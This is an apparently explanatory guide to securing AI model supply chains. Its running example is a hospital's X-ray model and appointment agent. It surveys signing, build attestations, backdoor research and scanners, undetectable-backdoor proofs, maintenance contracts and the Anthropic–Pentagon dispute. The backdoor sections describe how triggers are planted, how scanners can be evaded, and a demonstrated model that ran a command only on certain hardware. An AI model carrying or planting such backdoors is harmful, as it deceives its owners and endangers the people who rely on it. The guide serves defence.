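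A model download usually contains many files, and a signature on the weights alone would leave the chat template unprotected. Model signing solves this by hashing every file, listing the hashes and signing the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. Zeng and colleagues also mention C2PA, a standard for signed records that began with photographs and video and now covers models and training datasets. Adoption still seems patchy. In November 2026 Zeng and colleagues recommended that model-sharing sites show a model's provenance and audit status before anyone downloads it, which suggests that most sites did not already do so.

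#### Build attestations and SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far a customer can trust the record of how source files were built into a finished release. At build level 1, the supplier provides this record. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. Level 3 adds protections against tampering during the build, such as keeping the signing key away from the build steps and preventing one build from planting files in a cache that another will use. The attacker who put cryptocurrency-mining software into Ultralytics planted files in a cache this way.

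PyPI has accepted signed attestations since November 2024, but developers can still publish a library without one. A malicious release can also carry a valid attestation, as packages infected by the Miasma worm did, because a genuine build system will build and sign whatever source files it receives.

An attestation for a model could list the training data, script, starting model and computer used to produce it. The hospital could then reject a model that came from a technician's laptop instead of the firm's build system, but the attestation would not reveal a false label in the training data.

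#### AI bills of materials

Two common formats for software parts lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe models and datasets. Such a list is most useful after someone discovers a problem in a listed part. For example, if researchers find a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, the hospital can search its list and learn within minutes whether its appointment agent was built from that model.

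The supplier writes the parts list, so a dishonest contractor can leave out an adapter. Even an accurate list can name a dataset without showing that it is poisoned. Verma and Patel warn in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that backdoored models are nearly impossible to detect with software parts lists and code review, because the malicious behaviour is a statistical pattern in the weights.

#### Reproducible builds

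In a reproducible build, a second party repeats the build on a separate computer and checks that the two resulting files have the same hash. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both computers in the same way. Volunteers already check most of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, this way.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. Graphics cards can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. Training libraries have settings that fix the order, but they slow training somewhat. The second run may also need the same type of card and the same library versions.

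Retraining a small model to check an update may be worth the effort. Suppose the hospital can retrain the X-ray model overnight with the firm's images and script. If it gets an identical file, it knows the firm did not secretly train on something else, the easiest attack for a fine-tuning contractor. If the file is slightly different, the hospital can install its own version and discard the firm's. It still has to check the images and the script, because poison in either would affect both runs.

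#### An insider with signing rights

Suppose an employee of the maintenance firm who is allowed to approve releases adds a few hundred mislabelled X-rays to the training set and runs the firm's normal training job. The resulting model passes every check in the table because all the records are accurate. The build system attests to the job, the parts list includes the dataset, the employee signs the model, and the hospital reproduces it exactly in its own run.

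The firm can require two people to sign each model, though this has the same limits as any two-person rule. The hospital can also add its own signature after testing a model, and configure its servers to load only models that carry both the firm's signature and its own. A dishonest employee of the firm would then have to get the model through the hospital's tests as well.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

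A backdoored model can pass accuracy tests because they rarely contain the trigger. When Zeng and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 88 computer tasks, the original completed 41 and each of two backdoored versions completed 37. The four-task difference could easily be due to chance, and an owner who saw only a backdoored version's score would have nothing to compare it with.

The hospital could try to include the trigger by using more test cases. If a share *p* of ordinary X-rays contains the trigger, the chance that a random test set of *n* X-rays includes at least one is:

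1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*.

| Share of X-rays with the trigger | X-rays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The hospital's 2,000 test X-rays have only an 18% chance of including a trigger that appears in one X-ray in 10,000. Even if the test included it, one extra mistake would be hard to tell apart from the model's ordinary mistakes. If the attacker intends to add the trigger to an X-ray later, ordinary X-rays will not contain it, so testing more of them will not help.

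Guessing the trigger works no better for a language model. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000³ (1.25 × 10^14) possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years. Real triggers are often easier to set off than this suggests, because a model may respond to part of one, but the tester still needs some clue to narrow the search.

The research on compilers already gave the hospital a reason to test updates on its own type of server. *Weight2Shell* (2026), in which the security company CertiK reports its own demonstration, extends the problem to a language model that uses tools. It describes a model that behaved normally on an Nvidia card but ran a command on an Apple computer, although the weights were identical.

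### Comparing the new version with the old one

The hospital can compare the two versions' answers without knowing the right ones, so it can use far more X-rays than it has labelled. Suppose it takes 100 chest X-rays a day. The engineer can run last year's 36,500 through both versions and give a radiologist every X-ray on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1%, the radiologist has 365 X-rays to review, which takes about six hours at a minute each.

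Retraining is supposed to change some answers, so the radiologist would look for patterns among the changes, such as collapsed lungs that the new model misses in patients with the same pacemaker. A trigger found in one X-ray in 10,000 has a 97% chance of appearing in the archive, but probably in only three or four images, so the radiologist might well miss the pattern. The engineer can make it easier to see by sorting the disagreements by scanner, ward and implanted device.

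If someone planted the backdoor two years ago, the old and new models may give the same output for every image that contains the trigger. The hospital should therefore keep the model that passed its original acceptance test and include it in the comparison. The original model will be less accurate on images from newer scanners, so it will produce more disagreements unrelated to tampering.

#### Comparing the weights

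TechRadar's "Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code" reports that comparing a model with its original can reveal even tiny edits. After retraining, almost every weight differs, so the engineer has to judge whether the differences look normal.

Zeng and colleagues suggest checking how the weight changes are distributed across neurons. Fine-tuning and compression usually change many weights a little, while their attack changes the weights of a few neurons a lot. An engineer can calculate the total change for each neuron and investigate any that stand out. The method needs an authentic copy of the starting model, so the supplier must declare which one it used. It would miss a backdoor that was already in the starting model, or one that ordinary fine-tuning spread across many neurons.

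### Trigger reconstruction

A scanner can try to work out a trigger from the model itself. For an image classifier with few possible answers, it can search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give the same answer for most images. If a small patch makes the model label nearly every X-ray "normal", the engineer has good reason to investigate. Language models are harder to scan this way because they have tens of thousands of possible tokens and can produce answers of any length.

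Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for language models that Microsoft researchers released in February 2026. It uses the model's tendency to memorise poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and record what it writes. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
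2. Find pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and score its effect. A likely trigger draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the answer more predictable and changes it from the normal one.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Most generated a fixed hateful phrase when the input contained the trigger, and six generated insecure code.

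| Model | Fixed-phrase backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

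The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

The scanner didn't always need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code tests, the scanner found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger yet more than doubled the share of insecure code.

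The 88% detection rate for fixed phrases probably overstates how well the scanner would do against an unknown attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues created 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using two behaviours and two triggers. The search for a trigger doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, but the final step used one score designed for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A backdoor that quietly cancelled appointments might need a third score. The team also found that two earlier scanners performed worse on its models than the original papers had reported, and the same could happen to its own scanner on other models.

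Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who uses a model only through an online service can't run it. It works best when a trigger always produces the same answer, and the company has not tested it on models that handle images as well as text. The hospital could use it on the appointment agent but not on the X-ray model.

Triggers based on meaning are particularly hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only whether poisoned examples leak, and it did not use the scanner's full range of settings. Still, an attacker who avoids a fixed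 phrase seems to have a good chance of evading the scanner.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the investigator already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what kind of situation triggers it. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking for tampering in the weights

Another kind of scanner examines the weights for signs of an edit, without needing the original model. Zeng and colleagues tried this on 114 models they had backdoored and 103 public models they had not edited. They first gave each model to two AI agents, which had up to two hours to inspect it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the backdoored models but reached no decision on 102 of the 103 unedited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the unedited models, but also 47 of the backdoored ones.

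The team then built an automatic detector based on the agents' observations and the team's own knowledge of the attack. It combines five measurements of the last layer's neurons, such as the size of their weights and how strongly they favour a particular token. On models set aside for testing, it flagged 32 of 35 backdoored ones (91%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (10%).

Those results cover one attack method applied to three original models, and versions of all three appeared in both the training and test sets. A contractor who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning might leave none of the same signs. The hospital could still use the detector to look for this attack.

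Adapters are smaller than full models and easier to examine. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% accuracy on 500 adapters, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of the clean ones. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced a two-stage process for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment, described in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). Because this is a vendor's account of its own work, a buyer should ask how many clean and backdoored adapters the company tested, whether anyone outside the company made the backdoors, and how often the process raised false alarms.

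### What an alarm means

A scanner with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90% of backdoored updates and 2% of clean ones. Among 1,000 updates, it will on average flag:

- 0.9 backdoored updates (90% of 1)
- 20 clean updates (2% of 999).

About 4% of the 21 alarms are real. At the 10% false-alarm rate of Zeng and colleagues' detector, there would be nearly 100 alarms, and about 1% of them would be real.

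The hospital receives only 20 retrained models in five years, so a 2% rate would give it less than one false alarm on average in that time. Investigating one would be annoying but manageable. A site that hosts millions of models would have far more false alarms to investigate. Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or about one in 655,000. If backdoors in weights were equally rare, the same scanner would raise around 14,500 false alarms for every real one. Düzgün was looking for other kinds of tampering, so the figure is not a count of backdoored weights. The five malicious models had 2,428 downloads in total, which may include repeat and automated downloads.

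A second scan can make alarms more reliable. If the hospital runs the 21 flagged updates through another scanner with the same error rates, about 0.8 backdoored and 0.4 clean updates will fail both scans, so two-thirds of the remaining alarms will be real. This assumes that the scanners' errors are unrelated, but two scanners that check for the same sign in the weights may both flag the same clean model.

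In this example, passing the scan lowers the chance that an update contains a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. This improvement depends on the attacker not having the scanner. A contractor who can download it can try different backdoors until one passes, and then the 90% detection rate no longer applies.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

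The theorem compares an honestly trained classifier, *h*, with a backdoored one, *h*′. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper has separate results for a tester who can only query the model and for one who can also read its weights.

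#### A tester who can only ask questions

The result for a tester who can't see the weights applies to any classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a routine that checks for a digital signature hidden in the input. If *m* is the main part of the input and *s* its least important digits:

*h*′(*m*, *s*) = the attacker's answer, if *s* is a valid signature of *m*

*h*′(*m*, *s*) = *h*(*m*, *s*), otherwise

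A tester who can't forge signatures will not find any input on which the models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help, since each signature is valid for only one *m*. An X-ray has plenty of room for a signature, because an image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels has 4 million last digits that are invisible to the eye, and a common type of signature needs 512 of them.

The main assumption is that secure digital signatures exist. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography assumes they exist.

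#### A tester who can read the weights

A tester with the model file might find the signature-checking routine. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, which is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and runs the right algorithm, but secretly chooses the starting numbers, which should be random, so that they look random to anyone without the key.

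*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from a tester who can read the weights is a stronger guarantee than hiding it from an outside tester, because a tester with the weights can do everything an outside tester can, and more. However, the stronger guarantee applies to far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for a method called random Fourier features, assuming that a problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve. They gave a similar construction for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights, assuming that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in noisy data.

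*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't apply to ordinary pre-trained models, which have many layers and weights that don't follow a known random distribution. Later researchers have constructed undetectable backdoors for more general networks, but these backdoors rely on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern image networks and transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

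The 2022 proofs don't establish that a backdoor in the hospital's X-ray model would be undetectable, because the hospital has the model's weights and the model is a trained network with many layers. The proofs do rule out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model, so a supplier that offers such a guarantee is promising too much.

#### Why poisoned labels are different

A dishonest labeller has less power than the trainer in the theorem. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that a labeller can't plant a backdoor whose trigger is easy for the attacker to use but impossible for a defender to work out.

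The argument is that the model has to learn from the poisoned labels which inputs contain the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. In experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible to reconstruct.

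The defender needs examples of the trigger, which the hospital would probably get only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, chooses the random numbers or designs special training inputs. The proof is much more reassuring about what the hospital could learn by investigating the labelling firm than by investigating the maintenance firm.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

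If some backdoors are undetectable, an owner can try to make them harmless without looking for them. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to do this.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" showed that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can destroy a hidden signature, but the owner has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. An attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes, and enough noise to stop those might ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary X-rays.

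The third approach is to make the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Because the undetectable construction depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers, the customer has to supply them or verify that they are random. If the hospital repeats the maintenance firm's training run, it should choose the random starting numbers itself. Producing a formal proof of training takes much more computation than training alone, and the proof doesn't help when the customer also relies on the supplier to choose the data and design the model.

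*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes another method, which works for some problems. Suppose the correct outputs follow a linear function *f* with no constant term. To find *f*(*x*), the owner picks a random number *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. For example, if *f*(*x*) is 3*x* and the model has a backdoor at *x* = 7, the owner could pick *r* = 12. The model returns 57 for 19 and 36 for 12. The difference is 21, so the owner gets the right answer for 7 without giving the model the input that triggers the backdoor.

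The method also works for polynomials and one other family of rules. Nobody knows of a similar method for X-rays, because adding random numbers to every pixel and subtracting the model's answers would give a meaningless result.

#### The cryptographic results of 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic published one of the refutations as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The refutations don't contradict the theorem's assumptions, which require only that certain problems have no efficient algorithm. An algorithm can beat exponential time without being efficient. For example, one that took 2^√*n* steps would refute the hypothesis, but for *n* = 10,000 it would still need 2^100 steps, far beyond any computer.

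A proof that P equals NP, by contrast, would mean that one-way functions do not exist, and the 2022 results depend on their existence. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Anthropic and OpenAI also said in a joint statement in December 2026 that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. Outsiders can't yet tell whether these weaknesses affect signatures or lattice problems. A weakness in one signature method would not invalidate the general theorem, since an attacker could use another method, but it could be a more immediate problem for the hospital if its suppliers sign their updates with the weak one.

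*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes backdoors that a tester could not detect with any algorithm, even with unlimited computing power.

### An order of checks

The hospital should begin with quick checks that don't require anyone to open the file, because opening it to test accuracy may run hostile code.

| Check | Routine update | Major update | Emergency update |
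|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, hashes and list of changed parts | Before installation | Before installation | Before installation |
| Scan for hostile code, unexpected operations and leftover data | Before installation | Before installation | Before installation |
| Acceptance test on the hospital's type of server | Before installation | Before installation | Short test before, full test within 24 hours |
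| Comparison with earlier versions on archived X-rays | Before installation, if the model has changed | Before installation | Within 24 hours |
| Repeat of the training run | One retraining a year, chosen at random | Before installation, if the hospital has the data | Not needed, because the model should not change |
| Trigger and weight scans | Before installation, if the model has changed and a suitable scanner exists | Before installation | Not needed, because the model should not change |
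| Trial alongside the old system | Not needed | Several weeks | Not possible |

For a routine library patch, the most useful check is that the hashes of the model, templates and settings have not changed. For the quarterly retraining, the hospital should spend most of its time on the new images and labels and on the cases where the old and new models disagree. If it also repeats one of the year's four training runs, without saying in advance which one, a firm that secretly uses different data in one quarter has a 25% chance of being caught. A firm that does so every quarter is certain to be caught, provided the repeated run can reproduce an honest model exactly.

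A new model, a new supplier or a new type of processor calls for the full set of checks. During the trial, the old and new models both read every X-ray, but only the old model's results affect the order of the list. At 100 X-rays a day, a four-week trial adds only 2,800 cases, so it is better for finding faults in the new equipment than a rare trigger. The appointment agent needs a different trial, with invented patients and no access to real records. Its engineer should log every command and connection the agent attempts.

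An emergency update usually fixes a security hole in a library or in firmware. Once someone other than the supplier has confirmed the hole, the engineer should check the signature and make sure the update changes nothing else. A test on 200 X-rays takes a few minutes and would show whether the system still works. The 24-hour limit on emergency changes also applies, so the hospital should take the update out of service if the full tests have not finished by then.

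## Deciding how much a supplier may change after delivery

The hospital's checks work only if an update arrives as a file that an engineer must install. If the hospital rents the language model for its appointment agent as an online service, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the engineer has no file to hash or scan. The hospital's choice of how to buy and maintain the system, made long before the first update, largely determines how much the supplier can change.

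### Four ways to buy and maintain a model

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Security | Staying current | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | The supplier, at any time | The owner can test answers but cannot inspect files | Automatic | High, because the supplier can alter or withdraw the service |
| Fixed copy on the owner's machines | Only people to whom the owner gives access | The supplier cannot tamper later, but anything hidden at delivery stays | Falls behind | Low until the owner needs a replacement |
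| Updates that the owner approves | The supplier proposes a change and the owner installs it | Depends on how well the owner checks each update | Days or weeks behind | Moderate |
| Maintenance by the owner's staff | The owner's staff | Removes contractors' logins but not the risk from insiders | Depends on the staff's time and skill | High on a few employees |

A hosting supplier can change the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters or how much the model is compressed. Many suppliers sell dated versions that they promise not to alter, but the customer can check that promise only by monitoring the answers. Suppose the hospital sends its agent the same 400 test requests every week, and the agent normally gets 20 of them (5%) wrong. If an engineer investigates whenever there are 32 or more errors, there will be a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. A change that doubled the error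 rate would set off the alarm more than 90% of the time. A change that affected only one kind of request, or only requests containing a trigger, would probably go unnoticed.

A fixed copy removes the supplier's access but becomes outdated. The X-ray model would become less accurate as the hospital bought new scanners, and someone would still have to patch the libraries and firmware around it. A fixed copy can also stop working if it can't contact the supplier's licence server. The hospital can test for this before accepting the system by disconnecting a test server from the internet for longer than the licence period.

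Approving each update takes staff time. Reviewing disagreements between the old and new X-ray models would by itself take the radiologist about 24 hours a year. If the hospital can't spare that time, its right to approve updates will have no practical effect.

Doing all maintenance in-house avoids outside logins, but the two-person rule requires at least two engineers who understand the model, and a third to cover holidays and illness. Few hospitals would have enough work for three engineers.

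### Contractor-only and mixed maintenance

In mixed maintenance, the contractor does the specialised work, and the owner's staff install and check it and handle routine repairs. The invented costs below illustrate why this is often the practical choice.

| | Contractor only | Mixed | Own staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's fee per year | $120,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Owner's engineers per year | $0 | $70,000 (half of one engineer's time) | $420,000 (three engineers) |
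| Total over five years | $600,000 | $750,000 | $2,100,000 |

Mixed maintenance costs the hospital an extra $150,000 over five years. In the earlier example, an independent check, with suspension at the first detection, cut the risk posed by the firm's work from 1.0% to 0.2%. Preventing tampering would justify the extra cost on its own only if a successful attack did more than about $19 million of damage. But the engineer will also catch honest mistakes, which are probably much more common, and can keep the system running if the firm goes bankrupt.

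When the firm retrains a model and the hospital installs it, each can blame the other's work if the model fails, so the contract should make one party responsible for each component. Engineers who only approve other people's work may also forget how to do it themselves. The annual repeat of a training run gives the hospital's engineer practice as well as checking the firm's work.

An armed force has stronger reasons to train its own maintainers. A contractor's technician may be unable to reach a ship at sea, and a unit that has lost its network connection can't receive remote maintenance. But military staff change posts every few years and take their knowledge with them, so relying on them alone is also risky.

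### Two US definitions of supply-chain risk

US law gives the government special powers to exclude suppliers it considers too risky. The two main statutes look similar but differ on whether the supplier must be an adversary.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
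| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Phases named | Design to operation, including maintenance | The same, plus disposition and retirement |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology, including software and services |
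| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes, as a California court reads it | No, according to two of three appeal judges in Washington |

Both definitions therefore cover a hostile change during maintenance, and § 4713 also covers one at the end of a system's life. Both laws require the government to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the procedure under § 4713 for excluding a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts. The head of the agency must get a joint recommendation from its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, then notify the supplier and give it 30 days to reply. If there is an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier first and complete these steps later.

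The government may use these powers, but neither statute sets rules for how a supplier maintains a model. A private hospital does not need such a power because it can stop buying from a supplier it distrusts, subject to its contract.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used both statutes against Anthropic. No court has found that Anthropic tampered with its language model, Claude. The dispute is over whether a customer can treat a supplier as a security risk because the supplier could change later versions of a model and objects to some of the ways the customer plans to use it.

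#### The contract terms

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind.

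Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept, but it refused. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Formal designations under both statutes followed on 3 March.

The disputed terms limited what the department could do with Claude and gave Anthropic no right to alter it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing them, because it could not see how the department used the model. The department's case depended on inferring from Anthropic's objections that the company might act on them by changing the model.

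#### The department's case

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum behind the designations, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding. Before the designations, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

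The department's concern is strongest for newer versions of a model, which it will need and which the supplier trains. Soldiers may rely on the model in operations where a refusal or a wrong answer could lead to deaths. The department can't tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and tests can miss hidden behaviour. If the supplier openly opposes some lawful uses, the department has a reason to worry that a later version will resist them, and if it waits for proof, it could discover the problem in combat. Thayer, who supported the department in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

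#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied that it supplies a fixed copy of the model, which it cannot access, change or shut down once the department has installed it in its own secure systems. To change Claude's behaviour, it said, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

Michael later listed ways Anthropic could affect a model before and after delivery. The company answered that its engineers could reach an installed copy only with the department's permission and under its supervision. That would put them in much the same position as the hospital's maintenance technicians, so the protection depends on how well the department limits and watches their work.

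Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the department's terms and kept quiet. This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats the refusal as evidence of sabotage. It does less to reassure a customer worried about future versions, since a supplier can change its mind, come under new management or employ a dishonest engineer. But those worries apply equally to a supplier that accepts every term.

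#### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under § 3252. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, and held that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

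The department had ordered an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions, but did not claim the audit had found wrongdoing. Its records also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as ending its contracts in the ordinary way. The judge also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

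In its ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The risk was real but did not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, so the ruling gives owners of AI systems little reassurance about tampering through updates.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling and dissent

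On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that § 4713 covers a risk from any person and does not require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic might shape Claude "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on the company's actions rather than its reasons for them.

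The majority answered the argument about fixed copies by saying that Anthropic influences Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." It also held that the department could make a clean break with the company instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported similar concerns at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

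Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so required deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not think Congress had written the law for a contractor that openly enforced limits on the use of its product.

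The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they apply different definitions. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition.

#### What the rulings mean for a fixed copy

The majority was right that a fixed copy only postpones the problem, because an owner who wants a better model has to accept new weights from someone. But the risk from a new version arises when the owner installs it, and the owner chooses when to do that. The California court relied on this when it found that the department had shown no emergency. The department could keep the version it had tested, compare the new one with it, and refuse the new one if the results were unsatisfactory.

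Refusing an update gets harder the further the old version falls behind. If a competitor's model is nearly as good and the owner can switch within a few months, the supplier has little power over the owner. If no substitute exists, the owner may feel compelled to install an update it has barely checked. The hospital should therefore keep a second supplier's model in working order, at least for the appointment agent, even if it costs more or performs slightly worse.

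The designations also differed on when contractors could use Claude as a tool. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers said the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The department described its § 4713 designation as broader, barring contractors from using Anthropic's products on department contracts. A hospital that drops a supplier should decide whether its maintenance firm may still use that supplier's coding agent.

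#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

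The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because that court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until a court changes the outcome, the § 4713 designation stands, and a US defence contractor has to plan for the broader reading of the law.

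### Contract terms and whether they work

A contract term is most useful when the owner can detect a breach and respond without the supplier's help. The same term can therefore be much more useful for a model on the hospital's own servers than for one the supplier hosts.

| Term | What the hospital should ask for | Model on its own servers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of any change to weights, instructions, filters or compression | Enforceable, because an unexpected hash reveals a breach | Weak, because the hospital sees only the answers |
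| Approval rights | No change goes live without the hospital's signature | Enforceable, because the servers can reject unsigned models | Depends on the supplier keeping a dated version available |
| Named subcontractors | The name, work and location of each, with a right to refuse | Partly enforceable, because logs show accounts but not who is using them | Weak, because the hospital cannot see who has access |
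| Audit | Access to training data, scripts and login records | Practical with a small firm | Often limited to an outside auditor's report |
| Incident reporting | A report within 24 hours of a suspected breach | Weak, because the firm may stay silent | Weak, for the same reason |
| Retained old versions | Copies of approved models, with their data and scripts | Enforceable, if the hospital holds the copies | Weak, if the supplier holds the only copy |
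| Exit help | Six months of support at an agreed price | Partly enforceable, by withholding payment | Covers the hospital's data but rarely the model |

Notice and approval terms need a precise definition of a change. If the contract mentions only "new versions", a supplier could alter the system prompt or compress the model further without breaching the contract. The hospital should list the components whose alteration counts as a change, including the chat template and any adapter. It should also limit the supplier's right to make emergency changes. If the model runs on the hospital's own servers, the hospital can let the supplier send an urgent fix but decide for itself whether to install it.

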